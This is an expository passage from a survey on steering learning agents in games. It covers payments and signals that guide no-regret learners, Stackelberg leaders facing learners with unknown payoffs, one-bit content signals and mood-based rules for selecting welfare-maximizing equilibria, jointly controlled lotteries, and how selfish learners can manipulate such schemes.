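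If a hunter's partner always hunts Stag, Stag is worth 1 to the hunter and Hare is worth 0.6. The average payments approach 0.8 for Stag and 1.2 for Hare, so each action is worth 1.8 in total. From the difference between the payments, the designer learns that Stag is better by 0.4 without them. Unlike recommendations alone, payments also reveal the scale of the payoffs, because the designer knows how much each payment is worth.

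With several learners, the designer uses signals to study them one at a time. The learner under study gets a special signal, while each of the others gets a recommended action and a payment of 2 for obeying. Obeying is then better by at least 1 whatever happens, so disobedience must become rare. The designer goes through every combination of the other players' actions before moving on to the next learner. Because learners keep regret low separately for each signal, a learner's past earnings from obeying recommendations do not distort its behavior under the special signal.

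If regret for each signal stays below $C\sqrt T$, a designer can learn the payoff differences of a single learner with $m$ actions to within $\varepsilon$ in

$$O\!\left(\frac{m^3+C^2m^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

rounds. For several learners the number is a polynomial in $M$ and $C$, divided by $\varepsilon^2$. No method can avoid the $\varepsilon^2$, since a learner could act as if its payoffs were slightly different and still stay within the regret bound. This gives a minimum of $C^2/(4\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, or 2,500 for $C=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. The number of rounds must also grow at least roughly in proportion to $nM$, because each round reveals only one combination of actions.

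#### Equilibria that include payments

Once the designer knows the payoff differences, it must choose which outcome to aim for. In a *correlated equilibrium with payments*, the designer chooses a signalling rule and payments that may depend on everyone's recommendations and actions. Obeying the recommendation must be best for each player with the payments included. The designer's value is its own objective minus the payments actually made, and a linear program finds the signalling rule and payments that maximize this value.

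Payments can now continue forever if the designer values the added welfare more than the payments cost. In Chicken, every 0.1 by which $\alpha$ exceeds 1/2 adds 0.3 to welfare but costs the designer 0.4 in average payments to the two drivers. A designer who values a unit of welfare at 1 should stop at $\alpha=1/2$ and pay nothing. A designer who values it at 2 should pay each driver 1 per round to always Yield, for a net value of 24 − 2 = 22, compared with 21 at $\alpha=1/2$.

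The full method learns the payoffs, then steers the players to the estimated game's best equilibrium with payments, adding at least $2\varepsilon$ to each payment in case the estimate is wrong. Its average value falls short of the best possible by an amount that shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$. Against some no-regret learners, even a designer who knew the game could not do better in the long run than the best equilibrium with payments.

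*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* reduces the rounds needed to learn a one-stage game to about $Mn^3/\varepsilon^2$ and extends the approach to games with several stages. The designer sees only the path of play, learns the payoffs, and computes the target along the way. The shortfall from the best equilibrium shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$ and the average payments like $T^{-1/8}$. This answers a question Zhang, Farina and colleagues left open when they steered learners with known payoffs.

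### When the learning rule is unknown

*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) considers a designer who knows the game but not how the players learn. The players' next strategies depend only on their current strategies and rewards, as with people who react mainly to recent events. The designer pays the players but makes no recommendations, and gets only one run of $T$ steps.

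The designer has a list of possible learning rules that includes the true one, and can simulate each of them. A reinforcement-learning program then finds a payment strategy that does well on average across the list, judged by how close the players end up to the target and how much they were paid. When the list is short, the strategy depends on the players' current behaviour and the probability of each rule given what they have done so far. It can therefore start with payments that suit several rules and adjust them as those probabilities change.

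They tested this on a stag hunt that pays each player 5 if both hunt Stag and 2 if both hunt Hare, and pays 4 to a player who hunts Hare while the other hunts Stag. The learners were either slow, with an average learning rate of 0.7, or fast, with an average of 1.0. The table shows how often each strategy brought them close enough to the target within 500 steps, and at what cost, averaged over 25 starting points.

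| Payment strategy | Slow learners: success | Slow: cost | Fast learners: success | Fast: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Designed for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Adjusts to the evidence | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

Wrongly assuming that the learners are fast is a serious mistake, while wrongly assuming that they are slow wastes money. The adaptive strategy avoids most of both losses, but it still fails with about one in eight pairs of slow learners.

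Tracking every possibility becomes impractical when the list is long, so Huang and colleagues then divide the run into two stages. The designer first chooses payments that help tell the learning rules apart, then steers as if the most likely rule were true. In a test with ten players, some learned more slowly when payments were high, which prolonged the payments. Each player could be one of three types, giving 59,049 combinations. The designer identified the types almost perfectly after 30 steps, compared with more than 300 for random payments, and then came close to the results of a designer who knew the types from the start. This success depends on the true rule being on the list, and the method has no safeguard if it is missing.

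### When one player takes the designer's place

The person who wants to steer a learner may be another player in the game, called the leader, who can influence the learner only by choosing actions. In the following game, the leader chooses the row, the learner chooses the column, and the leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 0.1, 1 |

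Bottom is always better for the leader, so in the only Nash equilibrium the learner responds with Right and the leader gets 0.1. But a leader who could commit to playing Top half the time would make the learner indifferent. If the learner then chose Left, the leader would get 0.5. In this *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the leader commits to the best possible mixed strategy and the learner plays a best reply, breaking ties in the leader's favor.

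*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a leader who knows the payoffs can get almost this much from any no-regret learner in games where the learner has no weakly dominated actions. The leader gives up a little payoff to make the learner strictly prefer the action the leader wants. If the leader plays Top 55% of the time, Left is better for the learner by 0.1 per round. A learner with total regret of at most 1,000 over a million rounds can then choose Right in at most 10,000 of them, so the leader averages nearly 0.45.

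Deng and colleagues also show that the leader can do no better than the Stackelberg value if the learner has no swap regret or only two actions, or if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number. But many common algorithms mostly choose whichever action has done best so far, and in some games with three or more actions a leader can exploit this to earn more than the Stackelberg value. The leader's guarantee also weakens with more learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners where the leader gets less than the Stackelberg value. The leader can still secure the value of committing to a strategy when the learners respond with a correlated equilibrium.

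#### Why vanishing regret is not enough

If the leader does not know the learner's payoffs, it may be unable to get even the Stackelberg value. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves this with two games in which the leader has the same payoffs. The first is the game above, where the learner wants to match Top with Left and Bottom with Right. In the second, the learner always prefers Right, which gives it 0.1 against Top and 1 against Bottom, while Left gives it nothing. The leader's best option in the second game is to play Bottom and get 0.1.

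Suppose the leader knows that the game is one of these two, and the learner keeps choosing Right. If the learner always prefers Right, the leader loses 0.1 every time it plays Top, so a leader who does well in that game must soon play Bottom almost all the time. But the same leader would also play Bottom in the matching game if it saw the same choices. The learner would still have no regret, because Right is the best reply to Bottom. The leader would then get 0.1 per round instead of 0.5, without ever learning which game it was playing.

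Playing Top for longer may not reveal the learner's payoffs to the leader. For any method that does well when the learner always prefers Right, some learner is patient enough to wait out the experiments. This learner plays Right until the leader has played Top more often than the method normally would, then switches to a standard no-regret algorithm. The wait may last for the whole game, but before any switch the leader plays Top in only a vanishing share of the rounds, and Right is the best reply in all the others. The learner therefore has vanishing regret whatever the leader does. A leader who experimented long enough to outlast every such learner would lose a fixed amount per round when the learner always prefers Right.

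An outside designer who can pay the learner does not have this problem. With the leader playing Top, the designer would keep raising the payment for Left as long as the learner chose Right. The learner would soon have to switch to avoid regret, and the size of the payment at that point would show which game they were playing.

#### What the leader needs to know

A leader who knew the payoffs could steer the learner in either game, so the obstacle is learning them. An estimate is enough if the leader can get one in a vanishing share of the rounds. The leader then plays slightly inside the region where the estimate makes the desired reply best, to leave a margin for error. If the learner's regret is of order $\sqrt T$ and the estimate is good enough, the leader's average loss relative to the Stackelberg value shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar show that this rate is essentially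 the best possible.

The leader can get such an estimate if it knows something about the learning rule. If a learner with two actions always shifts towards the better reply to the leader's last strategy, the direction of each shift shows which reply is better. The leader could tell the two games apart by playing Top for one round, because the learner would move towards Left only in the matching game. In other games with two actions, the leader can find the point of indifference by binary search. For learners with more actions, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar consider mirror ascent, a family of gradient methods. If the leader knows the step sizes and the update formula, it can work out the payoffs from each change in the learner's strategy. By repeating each of its actions, the leader can average out any noise, including noise that the learner adds to hide its payoffs.

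The time needed can still vary greatly with how the learner learns. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) describes a game with $M$ actions where a leader can find the best commitment in a number of rounds polynomial in $M$ if the learner has no swap regret. If the learner follows past averages, the number can be exponential in $M$, because a long history takes many rounds to outweigh. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes a similar result for fictitious play, in which a learner always best-responds to the average of past play. In that case, the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the accuracy the leader wants.

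Learners without memory are not always easier to handle. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader who faces a player whose payoffs are drawn at random in every round. This player always chooses the best reply to the leader's strategy. If the leader sees only those replies and knows neither the possible payoffs nor their probabilities, no method can guarantee that the leader's average regret goes to zero. If the leader also learns the player's type after each round, it can keep its total regret over $T$ rounds to roughly $\sqrt T$.

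## How can learners pick the best equilibrium by signalling to one another?

A designer who watches the players cannot tell which equilibrium they value most, but each player can see how well it is doing itself. The players could therefore choose an equilibrium themselves if they could combine this private information. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) proposes a way to do this with one bit per learner. The learners try joint strategies at random. After each trial, every learner broadcasts a *content signal*, which is 1 if it accepts the joint strategy and 0 if not, without revealing its payoff or action. Each learner later settles on whatever it was playing most often when everyone sent a 1.

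### The signalling rule

Suppose a learner's payoff in a trial is $v$. If it could have earned more with another action, it signals 0. If it was playing a best reply, it signals 1 with probability

$$e^{(v-c)/t},$$

and 0 otherwise. Here $c$ is a ceiling on the learner's payoffs, and $t$ is a positive number that controls how quickly approval falls as payoffs fall. (Kiremitci and colleagues write the same probability as $\xi^{c-v}$, with $\xi=e^{-1/t}$.)

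The learners draw their signals independently, so the chance that all of them send a 1 is the product of their separate chances. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. If the joint strategy is an equilibrium with payoffs $v_1,\dots,v_n$, the chance of unanimity is

$$\prod_i e^{(v_i-c_i)/t}=e^{(W-\sum_i c_i)/t},$$

where $W=\sum_i v_i$ is welfare. If it is not an equilibrium, at least one learner sends a 0 and there is no unanimity. The ceilings are the same in every trial, so among unanimous trials each equilibrium appears in proportion to $e^{W/t}$, and the one with the highest welfare appears most often. No learner ever computes $W$.

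In the stag hunt, let $t=0.2$ and $c=1$. If both hunters hunt Stag, each is certain to signal 1. If both hunt Hare, each signals 1 with probability $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, and both do with probability 0.018. If one hunts Stag and the other Hare, each would have done better by switching, so both signal 0. When the hunters choose each action with equal probability, two signals of 1 are therefore about 55 times as likely to mean that both hunted Stag as that both hunted Hare.

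The exponential form matters because a linear rule can favour an equilibrium with lower welfare. If learners signalled 1 with probability $v/c$, the chance of unanimity would be proportional to the product of their payoffs. Suppose $c=10$, one equilibrium pays 9 and 1, and another pays 4 each. The linear rule gives unanimity with probability 0.09 in the first and 0.16 in the second, so it favours the second, although welfare is 10 in the first and 8 in the second. The exponential rule favours the first by a factor of $e^{2/t}$.

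Some designers may prefer the product because it rewards equal payoffs. For this case, Kiremitci and colleagues let learners apply the exponential rule to the logarithm of their payoffs. The probability becomes $(v/c)^{1/t}$, which is the linear rule when $t=1$.

### How high to set the ceiling

The rule is valid only if $c$ is at least the learner's highest payoff, since otherwise the formula gives a probability above one. A designer's rule must also satisfy obedience constraints, but here each learner's own best-reply test replaces those constraints. The table shows the results for the stag hunt with $t=0.2$.

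| Ceiling $c$ | Chance that one hunter signals 1 after both hunt Stag | After both hunt Hare | Odds for Stag | Unanimity in random trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.135 | 55 to 1 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 0.082 | 0.011 | 55 to 1 | 0.17% |
| 0.8 | 2.72, capped at 1 | 0.37 | 7 to 1 | 28% |

Setting the ceiling too high doesn't change the odds, but it wastes time because the hunters now agree only about once in 600 trials. If the ceiling is too low, all payoffs above it produce certain approval, so with a ceiling of 0.8 the learners could not rank two equilibria that both gave everyone more than 0.8. A learner that doesn't know the game has to guess the game's highest payoff, and it is safer to guess high.

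### From unanimity to a joint choice

Learners see everyone's bits but not one another's actions. Each learner can therefore only count how often it played each of its own actions in unanimous trials, and commit to the most frequent one. Because the learners count separately, they may commit to actions from different equilibria.

Suppose the first of two players chooses A or B and the second chooses A, B or C. Both get 1 if they play A–A, 0.9 if they play B–B or B–C, and 0 otherwise. A–A, B–B and B–C are all equilibria, and A–A is the best. With $t=0.5$, A–A gets unanimous approval 1.49 times as often as either B–B or B–C, so the second player commits to A. But the first player plays B in both of the other equilibria, so its count for B is higher than its count for A. It therefore commits to B, and both players get 0.

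The solution is a smaller $t$. Let $M$ be the number of equilibria and $\Delta$ the difference in welfare between the best and the second best. If

$$t<\frac{\Delta}{\ln M},$$

the best equilibrium appears more often than all the others put together, so every learner's count ends up pointing to it. That requires $t$ below 0.18 in this example and below 1.15 in the stag hunt. The learners know neither $\Delta$ nor $M$, so somebody has to choose $t$ cautiously, and a small $t$ makes unanimity rare unless everyone is close to their ceiling.

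The proof also assumes that a single equilibrium is best. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2025), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback*, an earlier version for ordinary repeated games, warn that with several best outcomes the learners can end up with an outcome that is arbitrarily worse. Ties are sometimes harmless, though. Chicken has two pure equilibria with welfare 9, and they differ in both drivers' actions. Whenever the first driver adds one to its count for Dare, the second adds one to its count for Yield. The same equilibrium is therefore always ahead in both drivers' counts, so after an odd number of unanimous trials the drivers coordinate on one of the two, and the random signals determine which.

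### What the learners need, and what they are guaranteed

A learner that sees only its own payoffs can't tell from a single round whether it was playing a best reply. The 2026 scheme therefore divides the trials into phases. Each learner picks a strategy at random at the start of a phase and follows it, except in a small share $\eta$ of rounds, when it picks an action at random. It then uses the payoffs from that phase to estimate what its strategy earned and what the best strategy would have earned, and sends its bit. This also works in stochastic games, where a strategy specifies an action for each state.

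Learners may also tolerate a small loss. A learner with tolerance 1 accepts any strategy whose payoff is within 1 of its best reply's. In Chicken, both drivers Yielding would then be acceptable, with welfare 12, because each driver gives up exactly 1 by Yielding. With unlimited tolerance, the scheme searches for the highest welfare, whether or not the outcome is an equilibrium.

The guarantee concerns a different kind of regret from the one used so far, namely the total welfare lost over $T$ rounds compared with the best equilibrium. Kiremitci and colleagues prove that its expected value is at most

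$$C_1+C_2\log T+C_3\,\eta\,T.$$

The logarithmic term is the loss from exploring. The last term is worse because it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. It arises because the learners judge each strategy while the others sometimes act at random, so they may choose an equilibrium that is best only under those conditions. In the stag hunt, this loss is zero unless $\eta$ exceeds 0.8, because up to that value Stag remains the best reply to a partner who is trying to hunt Stag.

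The theorem's constants are large. For the stag hunt with $t=0.2$, $c=1$, perfect estimates and a million rounds, the theorem requires about 2,400 phases of exploration. The hunters would likely need far fewer, since they approve of both-Stag in a quarter of all phases and so have a 99.7% chance of doing so at least once in the first 20.

A more serious problem is the number of joint strategies. Kiremitci and colleagues tested the scheme on randomly generated games with three learners, three states and three actions each. Each learner has 27 strategies, so there are 19,683 joint strategies. Over 50 runs, average welfare rose quickly and then levelled off near the best equilibrium, or near the highest possible welfare when the learners were fully tolerant. A second version, which mixes exploration with exploitation from the start, got there more gradually. The runs had a million phases of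 200 or 250 rounds, so the main version tried each joint strategy about 50 times. Although the scheme reduces communication, learners still have to search the joint strategies, and with ten states there would be about 200 trillion, too many to sample this way.

It also assumes that every bit reaches everybody. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (Kiremitci and Sayin, 2026) drops this assumption. Its learners communicate only with neighbours, over links that can fail, and pass on tables of who signalled what in the last few phases. With seven learners and three actions each, tables covering five phases did almost as well as full communication. Tables covering three phases were sometimes too short for a bit to cross the network. Learning was then slower and more erratic, but it still approached the target.

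### Moods without messages

The content signal comes from an older scheme with no messages at all. Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, wanted the turbines of a wind farm to maximize their total power, although no turbine could observe the others and nobody fully understood how they disturbed one another's wind. Each learner remembers a usual action and a usual payoff $u$, between 0 and 1, and has a private *mood*:

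- A content learner repeats its usual action, but experiments with another with probability $\varepsilon^k$, where $\varepsilon$ is small and $k$ is larger than the number of learners.
- A discontent learner picks an action at random.
- If a content learner's action or payoff changes, or if it was discontent already, it adopts the new action and payoff as its usual ones. It is then content with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u}$ and discontent otherwise.

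The content signal has probability $\varepsilon^{1-u}$ when $c=1$ and $t=-1/\ln\varepsilon$. All $n$ learners become content with a combination of actions with probability $\varepsilon^{n-W}$, so they settle most easily where welfare $W$ is highest. The learners don't test whether their actions are best replies, and the outcome need not be an equilibrium.

Marden and colleagues prove that only the combinations with the highest welfare are *stochastically stable*, meaning that as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the players spend nearly all of their time at them in the long run. But the long run can be very long. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, use a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0.5 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. A lone defector gets 0.8 and the other player gets nothing. Mutual cooperation therefore has welfare 1, and the next best outcome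 has 0.8. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $k=2$, the smallest value allowed for two players, the players cooperate only about half the time, by a rough calculation. To raise that to 90%, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.0000005. But then a content pair experiments only about once in two trillion rounds, so if they settle on the wrong outcome, they stay there for that long.

Simulations show the same difficulty. In a random game with ten players and two actions each, Kiremitci and colleagues ran the mood rule for ten billion steps with the best $\varepsilon$ they could find. It spent almost no time at the optimum, and average welfare was about 11% below the optimal level. The one-bit rule is faster because a bad combination lasts only one trial, whereas learners with moods keep playing it until one of them experiments.

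Another weakness of private moods is that discontent can spread only through payoffs. The theorem therefore requires *interdependence*, meaning that however one divides the players into two groups, each group can always change the payoff of somebody in the other. The stag hunt is not interdependent, because a hunter who hunts Hare gets 0.6 whatever the other does and so never notices that its partner is discontent.

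In the stag hunt, the moods favour the worse equilibrium. If a hunter experiments while both are hunting Stag, both usually become discontent. They then mostly return to Stag, but switch to Hare with a probability of order $\varepsilon^{0.4}$. If a hunter experiments while both are hunting Hare, only that hunter becomes discontent. For the pair to reach Stag, that hunter must become content with hunting Stag alone, which earns nothing, before it becomes content with Hare again. This has a probability of order $\varepsilon^{0.6}$. For small $\varepsilon$ the second probability is much lower, so the hunters spend nearly all their time hunting Hare.

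Later work has adapted the moods. *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) proves the same kind of result for games with random disturbances. Pradelski and Young restricted the search to Nash equilibria, and *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games* (2025) explains that two further moods, hopeful and watchful, let learners recognize one. In 2013, Menon and Baras had learners announce their moods. According to Kiremitci and Sayin, this replaces interdependence with the weaker condition that payoffs and messages together connect all the players, but the guarantee still holds only in the long run.

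### Learning with a common random number

The one-bit scheme chooses among pure strategies, so in Chicken it can find an equilibrium with welfare 9 but not the best correlated equilibrium, which has welfare 10.5. Borowski and colleagues do better by combining moods with a random number $z$ between 0 and 1 that all the players see in every round. A strategy divides this range into equal slices and assigns an action to each. For example, both drivers could Yield if $z$ is below 1/2, only the first could Dare if it is between 1/2 and 3/4, and only the second could Dare if it is above 3/4.

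The learners judge whole strategies over periods with three phases. In the first phase, each plays its usual strategy and records its average payoff. In the second, it may try another strategy. In the third, a content learner keeps the new strategy only if its average payoff was clearly higher, while the others check whether their own payoffs have dropped. Content learners experiment only with fixed actions, such as always Daring. At a coarse correlated equilibrium, no fixed action gives a higher average payoff, so a learner that experiments alone returns to its old strategy and nothing changes. Dislodging such an equilibrium takes at least two unlikely events at once, while one is enough to dislodge anything else. Discontent learners choose strategies at random and accept them with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u}$, as before, which favours equilibria with high welfare.

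Borowski and colleagues prove that in interdependent games, the learners spend nearly all their time at the best coarse correlated equilibrium that their slices can express. If the slices can't express any such equilibrium, the learners maximize welfare instead.

Four slices are enough for a welfare of 10.5 in Chicken. The earlier result that a public signal can only average Nash equilibria doesn't apply here, because these learners don't consider changing their action for a particular value of the signal. A driver who did so after seeing $z=0.3$ would Dare, since the other driver is about to Yield. Instead, these learners compare their strategy with always Daring, which gives 5.25 on average, exactly what they already get. The equilibrium would break down if learners kept their regret low for each value of the signal.

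The method is also slow. Borowski and colleagues simulated a two-player game in which the best outcome is a coin toss between two combinations of actions, which gives each player 0.8 on average. They ran the game 20 times, for 100,000 iterations each, and measured how much of the second half of each run the learners spent at that outcome.

| $\varepsilon$ | Time at the best coarse correlated equilibrium |
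|---|---|
| 0.15 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 16% |
| 0.015 | 84% |
| 0.01 | 87% |

They did not try smaller values because learning slows down so much. The simulations also used far shorter phases than the theorem requires. With two players and $\varepsilon=0.01$, each phase in the theorem lasts more than ten billion rounds.

### Making the random number together

Borowski and colleagues assume the players have a common random number, but players can produce one themselves even if they don't trust each other. Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns described the method, a *jointly controlled lottery*, in their 1960s work on repeated games.

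Two drivers want a fair coin toss to decide who Dares. Each writes down 0 or 1, and they reveal the numbers at the same moment. If the numbers match, the first driver Dares, and otherwise the second does. Suppose the first driver picks 0 or 1 at even odds, while the second cheats and picks 1 with some probability $q$. The numbers match with probability

$$\tfrac12 q+\tfrac12(1-q)=\tfrac12,$$

whatever $q$ is. Either driver can guarantee a fair toss alone, so neither can gain by cheating.

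The same idea works with more outcomes and more players. For the four slices in Chicken, each driver picks a number from 0 to 3, and the remainder after dividing the sum by 4 selects the slice. If at least one driver chooses uniformly and independently, all four slices are equally likely. Learners that already broadcast one bit per phase could use the same channel for this, since ten rounds of random bits give a common number with 1,024 equally likely values.

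The drivers have to choose their numbers simultaneously, because one who saw the other's number first would decide the outcome. People can ensure this with sealed envelopes, and programs can use cryptographic equivalents. The method produces only public signals, since each driver learns the whole result, so it can replace a traffic light but not Aumann's three cards.

### Withholding approval

Unlike a jointly controlled lottery, which nobody can bias, content signals are open to manipulation. They reveal welfare only if the learners send them honestly, and a selfish learner may have a reason to lie.

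Suppose two learners each choose X or Y and get nothing unless they match. If both choose X, each gets 6. If both choose Y, the first gets 8 and the second gets 3, so X has the higher total welfare, 12 against 11. Suppose also that each learner uses its highest payoff as its ceiling, 8 for the first and 6 for the second, and that $t=0.5$. If both are honest, unanimity is $e^2$, or about 7, times as likely after X as after Y. But the first learner can signal 0 whenever its payoff is 6. Unanimity then occurs only after Y, so both commit to Y and the first learner gets 8 instead of 6.

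The second learner can do the same and hold out for X. If both hold out, they never reach unanimity and have no basis for choosing an option. If each then picks an option at random, they match half the time. The payoffs from the signalling stage are as follows, with the first learner choosing the row.

| | Honest | Holds out for X |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Holds out for Y | 8, 3 | 3.5, 2.25 |

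The learners can't both be honest in equilibrium, because the first learner gains 2 by holding out. Holding out works only if the other learner gives in, as with Daring in Chicken, so the learners have replaced one problem of choosing an equilibrium with another.

A subtler learner could follow the formula with a smaller $t$ than everyone else. Kiremitci and colleagues note that this gives it more weight in the welfare that the group maximizes. With $t=0.2$ for the first learner and 0.5 for the second, unanimity favours Y by 55 to 1. They add that the distortion is small if all the learners use similar values. This limits the harm from careless choices of $t$, but it doesn't stop a learner from deliberately choosing a smaller one.

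Shah and Marden find the same weakness in the mood rule. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player who gives its own payoffs double weight moves the outcome from mutual cooperation to one where it defects and the other cooperates. They also prove that no rule based only on a player's own actions and payoffs can both maximize welfare in every interdependent game and give no player a reason to abandon it. In the proof, a selfish player runs the prescribed rule on false payoffs, treating 0.8 as 0.9, for example, and 0.5 as 0.02. The group then maximizes welfare as calculated from those false payoffs, which gives the selfish player its favourite outcome.

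One-bit messages alone don't stop a learner from faking its payoffs, although Shah and Marden suggest that communication might help. A learner that runs the honest signalling rule on false payoffs sends exactly the bits it would send if those payoffs were real. The others don't know its real payoffs, so they can't detect this from its signals.

The best-reply test limits the damage, since honest learners never approve of a strategy they could improve on, but this protection can fail once learners commit. In the last section's game, a leader chooses Top or Bottom, and the learner wants to answer Top with Left and Bottom with Right. The only pure equilibrium is Bottom–Right, which gives the leader a payoff of 0.1. Suppose the leader signals 1 only after playing Top. The learner approves when it has played Left, so it commits to Left. The leader then switches to Bottom and gets 1 in every round,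 while the learner gets 0. A learner that restarted when its payoff fell from 1 to 0 would avoid this, but the published scheme has no such check.

These problems need not arise if one engineer programs all the learners, as in a wind farm. Learners with different owners face the same problem as Myerson's buyer and seller, where keeping private reports honest meant giving up some of the gains from trade. A designer could remove the incentive to lie by paying each learner the sum of what the others earn, so that every learner wants the highest total welfare. But the designer would have to see all the payoffs to do this, and could then pick the best equilibrium without any content signals.
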